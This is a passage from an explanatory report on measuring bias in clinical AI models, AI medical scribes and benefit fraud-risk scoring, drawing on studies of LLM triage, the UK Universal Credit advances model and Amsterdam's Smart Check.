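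The results should include the catch rate for each kind of error, the number of errors reviewers added and the time they took. Reviewed outputs should be more accurate than both the unedited AI outputs and the work of unaided staff. If they are more accurate than the staff's work but less accurate than the unedited AI outputs, the tool is helping but the review is making its outputs less accurate.

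A hospital should repeat the test when its scribe improves, because doctors may check good drafts less carefully. Suppose a scribe makes 120 fabrications in 1,000 notes and doctors catch 60% of them, leaving 48 in the records. A better version makes only 60, but doctors have come to trust it and catch only 30%, leaving 42. Halving the scribe's fabrications has reduced the number that reach the records by only an eighth.

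## Measuring bias in clinical models and AI-written records

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group, as with the AI scribe that handled a regional accent badly. Analysts can find such gaps by comparing accuracy between groups. For software that writes text, they can also change the group stated in a case and see whether the output changes.

### Three sources of bias

The best-known example of a poor stand-in for need comes from a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and health systems spent less on Black patients because those patients had less access to care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. They estimated that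 removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An audit that compared the predictions with actual spending could have missed this, because a model can predict spending accurately for both groups and still rank their needs wrongly. The researchers found the problem by comparing the health of people in each group who had the same score. They then worked with the algorithm's maker on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Since then, much of the research on clinical bias has turned to language models, which have no single target, such as cost, for an auditor to inspect.

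Unequal measurement is hard to detect because the reference standard can contain the same bias as the model. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a matched comparison in which African American patients in emergency departments received less urgent triage scores and waited longer than White patients. A model trained on those scores would learn to score patients the same way, and a hospital that tested it against the same scores would conclude that it was accurate. Pulse oximeters can cause a similar problem. They estimate blood oxygen through the skin and tend to read too high in people with dark skin, so a model that relies on them may underestimate how ill those patients are.

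The remaining source of bias is thin data, meaning too few examples from some groups. Young and Matthews cite a test of commercial software that classified people's gender from photographs. The software misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A skin cancer model trained mostly on pale skin could similarly make more errors on darker skin. Collecting more examples can fix thin data, but it does not help with a bad target or biased measurements. More spending records, for example, would only have helped the cost algorithm predict spending more precisely.

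### Comparing accuracy between groups

Suppose a model has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups of 1,000 patients, A and B, but the illness it screens for is twice as common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 200 | 100 |
| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
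| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

An ill patient has the same chance of a flag in either group, and so does a healthy one. But a flag is right two times in three in group A and less than half the time in group B. The reason is in the formula for positive predictive value, where prevalence is the share of patients who are ill:

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

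The hospital could raise the positive predictive value in group B by flagging only patients with higher scores. If the stricter threshold flagged 60 ill patients and 30 healthy ones, that value would be 67% in both groups, but the model would miss 40 ill patients in group B instead of 20. Young and Matthews cite a proof by Chouldechova that no model can satisfy all such criteria at once when a condition is more common in one group, except in special cases such as a model that makes no mistakes.

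The hospital therefore has to decide which measure matters most for each decision. For a sepsis alert, a missed case can be fatal, so sensitivity should come first. If a flag leads to a biopsy, the hospital should also compare specificity, because healthy people who are flagged undergo an unnecessary procedure. Positive predictive value matters most to whoever responds to the flags. Nurses who learn that most alerts for group B are false may answer them more slowly, which would harm the patients in that group who are ill. Choosing which benefit claimants to investigate involves the same conflict, though the harms are different.

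Calibration matters when people use the predicted number itself, for example when a doctor and patient weigh a 12% risk of stroke against the side effects of a drug. To check it, an analyst sorts patients into bands of predicted risk and compares outcomes between groups within each band. If 30 of 100 men with a predicted risk of about 30% have the event, but 45 of 100 women do, the model is underestimating women's risk. A programme that admits the patients with the highest scores would then pass over women who need it more than some of the men it admits.

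The share of patients flagged is a poor test of bias by itself. The model in the table flags 24% of group A and 17% of group B, and this gap comes entirely from the difference in illness between the groups. A hospital should choose its main measure before it sees the results, because with four or five to pick from, it could usually find one on which its model looks fair.

### Changing only the patient's group

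To check for bias in a language model that recommends treatment, auditors can use a counterfactual test, in which they change only the patient's stated group and compare the outputs. This test is useful because such models do not usually give a probability that an analyst can compare with outcomes. If the model recommends a scan for a man with abdominal pain but not for a woman with the same history and test results, either the patient's sex or chance must explain the difference.

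The largest test of this kind is by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, which appeared in Nature Medicine in 2025. The team gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half synthetic. Each case came in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and the models produced more than 1.7 million outputs. They were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that LGBTQIA+ subgroups received recommendations for mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as other groups. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients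 labelled as high-income, and no further testing more often for those labelled as low-income, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*

These results are strong evidence that the models responded to the labels, but a hospital would need absolute rates, not just ratios, to judge how many patients would be affected and how much harm to expect. A sixfold increase could take a recommendation from 1% of cases to 6% or from 10% to 60%. Mount Sinai, where much of the team works, describes the models as changing their decisions "occasionally".

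Counterfactual tests are also easy to get wrong, because language models often change their answers even when the input stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026) measured how often this happens in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* When they gave one Mistral model the identical case twice, its decision on whether to recommend a strong opioid changed 16.0% of the time. When they also changed the patient's name to one associated with another group, it changed 18.9% of the time. An auditor with only the second figure would probably have attributed all of those changes to the name.

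Adding any label can also affect triage levels. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), stating that a patient needed an interpreter changed 5.40% of one model's triage levels, while stating that the patient spoke English changed 6.25%. The first figure alone would look like bias, so auditors should compare labelled versions with each other as well as with an unlabelled one.

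Using a single name to represent a group can also mislead. In the pain study, a Google model, Gemma 3, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. The researchers had used two names for White men, and nearly all of the gap came from one of them, Greg Baker. The average difference from the other name, Todd Walsh, was 0.01 points on a ten-point scale. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men in the model's pain ratings.

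The wording of the cases also affects whether a test can detect bias. In a pilot, the researchers included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. A copied rating can't reveal bias, so the researchers replaced it with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

### Results for newer models

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, reports that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it (93.7%). However, studies that find no bias may be less likely to be published, and the 2026 results are more mixed.

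The pain study found very little bias. Its main test used 50 clinician-written cases, with patients of four races and two sexes, to test models including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Across the whole study, none of the 1,386 comparisons with White men remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Six did when the correction was applied within each model separately, and all six favoured Black patients. The results on the clinician-written cases ruled out differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point. The opioid results were less certain, and some comparisons could not rule out a gap of about 16 percentage points.

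Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. Across the models, the share of responses recommending the higher opioid dose for a White man ranged from 6% to 93%. The clinical expert always chose the lower dose. The model at 93%, a small version of Llama 3.2, treated the patient groups almost identically but agreed with the expert only 5% of the time, so a model can pass a bias test and still be inaccurate. One Gemma 3 model recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often when the researchers ran it through an online service, at higher numerical precision, than when they ran it on their own computer. A hospital should therefore test the exact set-up it plans to use.

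Triage tests have found larger effects. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews took more than 9,000 real emergency visits from a Boston hospital, gave each patient an invented name, and made a second version of each case with the gender swapped. Five models gave the two versions different urgency levels in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. Nemotron-3-Super, which had the highest rate, was slightly more likely to undertriage men (rate their cases as too low in urgency) than women. DeepSeek-V3.1 undertriaged women 2.15 times as often as men. An audit should therefore report both how often the answer changes and which group is worse off.

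DeepSeek's urgency levels were nevertheless about equally well calibrated for men and women when the researchers compared them with later hospital admissions, so a hospital that checked only calibration would have missed the bias. Counterfactual tests can also miss bias, because they detect only the effect of the label. If women with heart attacks more often have symptoms that a model handles badly, the model may miss more of their heart attacks, yet give the same answer when an auditor changes "woman" to "man". A hospital therefore also needs accuracy figures for real patients in each group.

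An obvious remedy is to remove name, age and gender from each case. This cut the share of pairs in which Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer from 11.7% to 0.5%, an almost inevitable drop because the two versions of each case become nearly identical. More usefully, the model's agreement with human triage levels fell by only 2.3%. Asking the models to reason step by step, by contrast, reduced that agreement for all five and made four of them change their answers more often.

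Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested whether signs of a patient's income affect triage. In every version, the patient described two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of dangerous pressure in the skull. Some versions added details about the patient's insurance, work or housing, and others added only a US ZIP code.

| Model | Sent to the emergency room, lowest and highest rates across stated circumstances | Difference between low-income and high-income ZIP codes |
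|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% to 73% | 11.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% to 100% | −0.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% to 100% | 2.0 points |

Gemini and Claude sent patients who seemed poorer to the emergency room more often. The pattern was weaker for GPT-5.4-mini. Only Gemini responded reliably to the ZIP code, in all six pairs of areas. None of its 2,100 explanations in that part of the test mentioned income or location, so a reviewer reading them would not have noticed the ZIP code's effect. The test used a single set of symptoms and only 30 responses for each stated circumstance, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain for other patients.

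### Gender in summaries of care records

Bias in a summary may be only a change in emphasis, which accuracy figures do not capture. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) studied descriptions of older people's care needs written by social workers in London. Rickman used a language model to make male and female versions of 617 records, leaving out any that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as a record mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

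Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma's summaries used 4.7% more physical health terms and 8.1% more mental health terms for men than for women. The word "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 for women. "Complex", often in the phrase "complex medical history", appeared 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

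These differences came mainly from omissions. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original records and found only 18 hallucinated terms, 11 about women and seven about men. An audit for fabrication alone would have found Gemma's summaries almost equally good for both sexes.

The overall differences in health terms are modest. The significance tests slightly overstate the evidence for them, because they treated every word as independent even though the words came from repeated summaries of the same records. The differences for single words are more convincing, because Rickman also checked those record by record. The study did not test whether social workers would give women less care after reading the summaries. That is plausible, because councils allocate care by need, but visiting the person could correct a misleading first impression.

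Both models date from 2024. Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. The method remains useful, and a council could repeat it on its own records whenever a supplier changes the model, but it should check its measuring tools first. Rickman tried three programs that score how positive or negative a text is, and dropped one because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records.

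### How speech recognition makes errors unequal

When an AI scribe's speech recognition is less accurate for some patients, their notes will contain more errors even if the language model treats every transcript alike. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, points out in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that "do" and "don't" sound very similar. If the software mishears a patient who says "I don't take the blood thinner", the note may list a drug the patient doesn't take. An LLM judge that checks the note against the transcript will find the statement supported, so only someone who listens to the recording can catch the error.

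Speech recognition software can also insert whole sentences that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia, who tend to pause for longer, and the software seems to have filled some of the silences with likely text. Whisper has changed since the study, but any system that predicts likely words could fail in a similar way.

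In the more recent comparison of 11 AI scribes with human note-takers described earlier, TechTarget reports that the scribes were less consistent than the humans in scenarios with background noise, face masks or non-native English speakers. This suggests that accents can be a problem, but the study used only five visits, each with different medical content, so it cannot separate the effect of an accent from that of a harder case.

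A hospital could isolate the effect of accent by having people with different accents record the same script. Reviewers would then compare each note with the script and count the fabrications and omissions. Word error rate, the share of words the software gets wrong, is quicker to calculate, but neither measure accounts for how serious the errors are.

AI scribes need a separate test for visits with an interpreter, because most things are said twice, in two languages, and a third person does much of the talking. A scribe might record the interpreter's question as the patient's answer, or attribute a relative's illness to the patient because the interpreter says "she" for both. If the scribe processes only the English half of the conversation, it will also copy any mistake the interpreter makes. A bilingual reviewer should therefore check some of the sampled notes against what the patient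 originally said.

### Obstacles in live use

Some hospitals already track bias continuously. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs and monitors AI for reading medical images, installed at six Canadian hospitals. The software keeps recalculating each model's accuracy and calibration by age, sex, and race or ethnicity, and reports the results. If a gap between groups exceeds a set limit, the hospital returns the model to silent mode, where it runs without showing its results to clinicians, and withdraws it if the problem remains.

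To measure bias, a hospital needs to know which group each patient belongs to, but many records lack this information. Leaving out these patients can hide the worst results. For example, a sepsis model might catch 80% of cases in every recorded ethnic group but only 50% among patients whose ethnicity is missing. People who arrive unconscious or do not speak the staff's language may be more likely to have gaps in their records, so the hospital should report "unknown" as a separate group. It could instead guess ethnicity from surnames or addresses, but wrong guesses would put patients in the wrong groups, which usually makes a real difference look smaller.

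Clinicians' ratings are not a good substitute for accuracy figures. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated only 14.9% of the AI reports, and Kadoury and colleagues warn that the clinicians looked more often at cases where something seemed wrong. If clinicians are quicker to doubt the software's results for one group, they may rate those results lower even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

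Bias is also hard to measure in small groups. If a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a year among patients from one minority and its model flags 16, the measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Combining several minorities into one group narrows this range but can hide a failure that affects only one of them.

With so few cases, a result of "no significant difference" may mean very little. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health tool gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17.0% of test cases with Black patients and 14.3% of those with White patients. The difference was not significant, but the data were compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage. Before testing, a hospital should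 decide how large a gap it would tolerate. It can then conclude that the groups are similar only if the whole range of gaps compatible with the data falls within that limit.

Barriers to care can distort even a large sample. In the table above, 100 people in group B were ill. Suppose another 100 were ill but undiagnosed because they could not get to a doctor, and the model flagged only 20 of them because their records were sparse. The hospital would still measure 80% sensitivity, but the true figure would be 50%, because the model flagged 100 of the 200 ill patients. The hospital would also count those 20 correct flags as false alarms, so it would measure a positive predictive value of 47% instead of the true 59%. An analyst who responded to the low predictive value by raising the threshold for group B would cause the model to miss even more ill patients.

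The hospital cannot find these patients by recalculating results from existing records. It could offer the same diagnostic test to a random sample from each group, including people the model did not flag, and make it easy for them to attend. A cheaper check is to compare signs of illness that depend less on a past diagnosis, such as current blood pressure, among patients with similar scores. This still leaves out people who never come to the hospital.

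### When a difference is justified

Some differences in treatment between groups are medically justified. A woman of childbearing age with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test before a CT scan. A homeless patient may need a different discharge plan because they have nowhere to keep insulin cold. In these cases the doctor can openly give a reason based on the patient's own body or circumstances. It is much harder to justify treating one group less urgently than another for the same kind of heart attack.

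Group averages make bias harder to measure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked seven language models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. They told the models that the children differed in only one characteristic, such as race or household income, and were otherwise equal. The models chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions, and most of them usually rated Black and Hispanic children as higher-risk than White children.

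Obesity is more common among low-income, Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so the answers partly reflect real statistics. But much of that difference comes from factors such as diet, safe places to play and access to care, which were equal in the prompt. A clinic that knows a child's diet, weight and family history has less reason to use the average for the child's race. The questions also had the models compare two groups directly, which doctors rarely do, so the results do not show that the models would treat such children differently.

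A similar question applies to Wong's triage results. Sending poorer patients to the emergency room could be sensible, because US emergency departments must treat people who cannot pay, and advice to see a specialist next week is useless to someone who cannot get an appointment. Wong accepts that this may be right for some patients, but objects that a ZIP code is weak evidence of whether a particular person has a doctor. The assumption about access to care also never appeared in the model's output, so the patient could not correct it.

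Wong's strongest argument is that these symptoms need urgent assessment whatever the patient's income. Gemini advised patients from high-income areas to go to the emergency room only 58% to 72% of the time, depending on the area, and poor access to care cannot explain the remaining cases. On this view, the richer patients received worse advice.

Wong added an instruction to ignore occupation, insurance and address, which reduced Gemini's ZIP code gap from 11.4 points to 5.8 but widened the gap in one of the six pairs. A smaller gap is not always an improvement, because a model can narrow it by sending fewer poor patients to the emergency room. For symptoms this serious, a hospital trying to reduce the gap should check that the referral rate has risen for patients from richer areas and has not fallen for those from poorer ones.

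## Measuring bias in benefit fraud-risk scoring

Bias in a fraud-risk score is unusually hard to measure because a benefit agency rarely learns the truth about claims it does not investigate. It therefore knows far more about the claims its software flags than about the rest.

### How old investigations shape a new score

Developers build a fraud-risk score by training a model on past claims with known outcomes to find features that were more common among the fraudulent ones, such as several recent changes of address. The model then scores each new claim, and staff review those above a threshold.

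The known fraud outcomes come only from claimants whom someone chose to investigate. Suppose an agency has two groups of 10,000 claimants, and 200 people in each group commit fraud. Investigators trust the second group less, so they check a random 30% of it and a random 10% of the first. They find 60 frauds in the second group and 20 in the first. If the developers treat everyone who was not investigated as honest, the model will estimate that people in the second group are three times as likely to commit fraud. This is the same selective-labels problem that makes appeals a poor guide to wrong denials, but here it distorts the model itself.

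Training only on investigated claims avoids this mistake but can cause the opposite one. If investigators opened files on the trusted group only when they had strong evidence, a larger share of those files would have ended in a finding of fraud, and the model would learn that the trusted group is riskier. An auditor therefore needs to know how investigators picked their cases before guessing which group the bias favors.

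Investigators' conclusions can be biased, like the triage scores in emergency departments. In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warns that if caseworkers made more mistakes about one ethnic group, a model could learn that this group commits more fraud. Once the model is in use, its flags determine whom staff investigate next, and the results may become training data for the next version.

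### Flag rates and hit rates

Suppose a model scores 10,000 claimants in each of two groups, and staff investigate everyone it flags.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 600 |
| Fraud confirmed | 90 | 120 |
| Flag rate (flagged ÷ claimants) | 3% | 6% |
| Hit rate (confirmed ÷ flagged) | 30% | 20% |
| Needless reviews | 210 | 480 |

The hit rate is the same as the positive predictive value. Group B's lower hit rate is more worrying than its higher flag rate, since it suggests that the model flags people in group B on weaker evidence. As in medicine, a higher flag rate does not prove bias by itself.

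A hit rate is an average over all the flagged claims. If group A includes a few organised frauds that are easy to spot, they will raise its hit rate even if the model treats borderline claims in both groups identically. To check for this, analysts can compare hit rates among claims from each group that scored just above the threshold.

The rate of needless reviews measures the burden on honest people. Staff needlessly reviewed 2.1% of group A and 4.8% of group B, a ratio of 2.3, which is larger than the ratio of 2 between the flag rates. Whenever the group with the higher flag rate has the lower hit rate, the ratio between the needless review rates will be larger than the ratio between the flag rates.

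The table leaves out the fraud that the model missed. Both of the following possibilities fit the agency's records.

| Fraud among unflagged claims | Total fraud, A | Total fraud, B | Share of fraud caught, A | Share of fraud caught, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in A, 3% in B | 1.9% | 4.0% | 48% | 30% |
| 3% in A, 1% in B | 3.8% | 2.1% | 24% | 56% |

Group B gets twice as many flags as group A. If unflagged fraud is more common in group B, that group also commits about twice as much fraud as group A. But if unflagged fraud is more common in group A, then group A commits nearly twice as much fraud as group B.

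Only a random sample of unflagged claims can settle this, and investigating 1,000 from each group would be enough here. Finding 10 frauds in one sample and 30 in the other would imply true rates of roughly 0.5% to 1.8% and 2.1% to 4.3%, respectively. The other 1,960 reviews would be of honest claimants, nearly three times as many as the model caused, so the agency should ask little of claimants during these checks and keep paying them in the meantime.

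An agency can measure the burden on honest claimants fairly well from flagged cases alone, without the sample, as long as its investigators reach the right conclusions. Because fraud is rare, honest people make up almost all of both groups, and the model flagged about 2% of honest people in group A and 5% in group B under either possibility.

### The Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is the main UK benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model since May 2022 to flag potentially fraudulent requests for advances. The department trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. An employee reviews each request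 the model rates as high risk, then approves or declines it.

The main evidence on bias is the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which assesses the model's fairness on requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. For each group, the department calculated how often the model flagged requests and how often those flags were correct, both relative to a comparison group. It counted a flag as correct if an employee declined the request. The last column below is the product of the two ratios, which shows how often requests were both flagged and declined, relative to the comparison group.

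| Group | Compared with | Flag rate | Hit rate | Flagged and declined, per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
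| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The clearest problem is with older claimants. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff were much less likely to decline the older group's requests. As with groups A and B, the gap in needless reviews must have been even wider than the gap in flags. The ratio of 49 for people over 65 is based on only 0.1% of the data. Few people of that age can claim Universal Credit, so the model may be treating whatever makes their claims unusual as a sign of fraud.

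The department considers a result good if both ratios move in the same direction. The result for couples passed this test because they had fewer flags and fewer correct flags than single people. But the test ignores the size of the ratios. The model flagged couples 83% as often as single people, although couples had only a fifth as many flagged and declined requests. A flag on a couple's request was therefore about a quarter as likely to be correct as a flag on a single person's. People who reported an illness also had about a fifth as many flagged and declined requests as their comparison group, but they had only 37% as many flags. The department's plan to reduce disparities mentions only age and nationality.

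The department arguably judged its model too harshly on its treatment of non-UK nationals. Flags on this group were about as likely to be correct as flags on UK nationals, as expected if the model held both groups to the same standard. Honest non-UK nationals still faced more than twice as many needless reviews as honest UK nationals. This conflict between fairness measures also affects clinical models. The comparison of flags assumes that staff decide fairly. If they decline requests more readily when they cannot verify a foreign document, those wrong refusals count as correct flags.

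The department could test for bias by only one of the nine characteristics protected by UK equality law, which was age. It asks claimants about characteristics such as ethnicity in an optional questionnaire, and fewer than 70% of the claimants the model flagged gave a usable answer. The department therefore did not test for bias by race, sex or disability, and it could not test combinations of characteristics, such as age and sex. It could fill part of this gap by surveying a random sample of people whose requests the model flagged but staff approved, because their reviews were needless.

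According to the assessment, the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample, which combined random low-risk and random high-risk requests "in equal proportions". That description cannot be complete, because if half the sample were high-risk requests, its hit rate would be at least half the model's, and the model could be at most twice as effective. The department may have reweighted the sample to resemble all requests, which would make 2.9 a fair comparison with random selection.

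Even so, the assessment gives only this ratio, not the model's hit rate, though the department's figures allow a rough upper limit. The department estimates that fraud and error accounted for at most £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances that year, or 7.5%. If the share of fraudulent requests was similar, the hit rate would be 2.9 times that, or about 22%, and more than three quarters of the people flagged would have made honest requests.

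The department also has much of what it needs to estimate missed fraud, because it sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests. Publishing what staff found for each group it can identify would let readers compare missed fraud across those groups, which flag rates and hit rates don't measure.

### Whether the model is proportionate

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that it was proportionate to keep using the model while retraining it. It mainly compared the model with two alternatives, doing nothing about fraud or checking everyone, as it did when all claimants had to attend an appointment before receiving an advance. With the model, most people avoid such checks. When staff approve a flagged request, the claimant typically gets the money one day later than someone whose request raises no concern. Anyone refused can apply again without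 losing the underlying Universal Credit claim.

A one-day delay is a modest burden for most people, though perhaps not for someone with no money for food. The figure is a median, so it does not show how long the slowest cases took. It also excludes honest people whom staff wrongly refused.

The model's financial benefit is also small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, puts the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 declined requests. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) estimates that all of the department's counter-fraud work saved £4.5 billion between April 2022 and March 2025, so the model contributed about 0.1% of those savings.

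Schofield argues that the department's controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported around 100,000 fraudulent advances in 18 months, worth an estimated £100 million to £150 million, compared with the £0 to £60 million that the department estimates for 2024–25. But other controls changed over the same period, and Schofield acknowledges that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure advances fraud precisely. The model may deter some fraudsters, but there is no good way to tell how many. Its cost is also unknown, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

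Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that such limited savings raise questions about proportionality. Amnesty International went further in evidence to MPs, arguing that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination and then used this as an excuse. Critics also object to the secrecy. Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department went to court to withhold details of the model's data risks. In December 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions published an official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, but Trendall counted 17 fields with information withheld. The department says the details could help fraudsters, which is a good reason to hide the model's inputs and threshold but a much weaker reason to hide its overall hit rate.

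One of the department's safeguards has some outside support. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes a three-year investigation by the campaign group and a coalition of disabled people. They learned that caseworkers receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores. Foxglove does not name the model, but the department describes the same arrangement for advances. Foxglove concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of a caseworker's review.

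This arrangement makes the hit rates more trustworthy, because an employee who cannot see the score cannot simply agree with it. But it does not reduce unequal flagging. A 60-year-old whose request the model flags still has to wait for a review, even if the reviewer is fair.

The IMA, which monitors the rights of European citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) accepts the department's assurance, based partly on classified information, that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. This may well be true, but it does not explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Even without using nationality, a model can pick up a group's characteristics from other details of a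 claim.

Auditors have added little about the advances model itself. Davies (2026), in *Report on Accounts*, reports that overpayments fell from 9.7% to 8.5% of Universal Credit spending, mostly because earnings fraud fell. The report does not assess the model, so the fall is not evidence that it works. Trendall reported in April that the Department for Work and Pensions planned to describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment", and the department wrote to MPs about that assessment in July (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026).

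In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, what proportion of those referrals staff upheld and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The statement could be literally true, because the advances model refers requests for a check before payment, but it could easily suggest that no model selects claimants for scrutiny. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to choose which existing claims to review.

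### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had strong reasons to take bias seriously. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a scorecard that counted gender, education, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors, so some groups got higher scores by design.

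The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, which caseworkers had decided until then. The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's previous benefits, total assets and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that shows how each input affects the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

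The city defined fairness as honest applicants from different groups having the same chance of being wrongly investigated. Leaving nationality and gender out of the model did not prevent bias. When staff ran the first bias test in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The Pulitzer Center reports that journalists who obtained the model confirmed the bias.

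The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Without this comparison, the city could not have known whether the model would make the existing process more or less fair, or just wrongly flag different people. The UK assessment has no such comparison, so it does not show whether employees choosing requests by hand would also have singled out older people.

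To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, giving less weight to past cases in which applicants with non-Western nationalities had made significant errors and more weight to such cases among applicants with Western nationalities. Features common among non-Western applicants then added less to an applicant's risk score. In a new test, the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

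The city's advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates still wanted the project stopped. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. More than half of investigations found no wrongdoing, and city officials thought the model would spare people unnecessary ones. They projected that it would keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. The dispute was therefore partly about whether the model would choose whom to investigate better than caseworkers did, although some opponents would have objected even if it had.

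Amsterdam tested Smart Check on live applications from April to July 2023. Before the pilot, the city had announced that Smart Check selected cases better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. In the pilot, the city found that the system was neither fair nor effective. The bias had changed direction, with Dutch nationals and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city stopped using Smart Check in September 2023 and abandoned the project. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, still repeated both of the claims made before the pilot in September 2025.

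### Why the correction failed in live use

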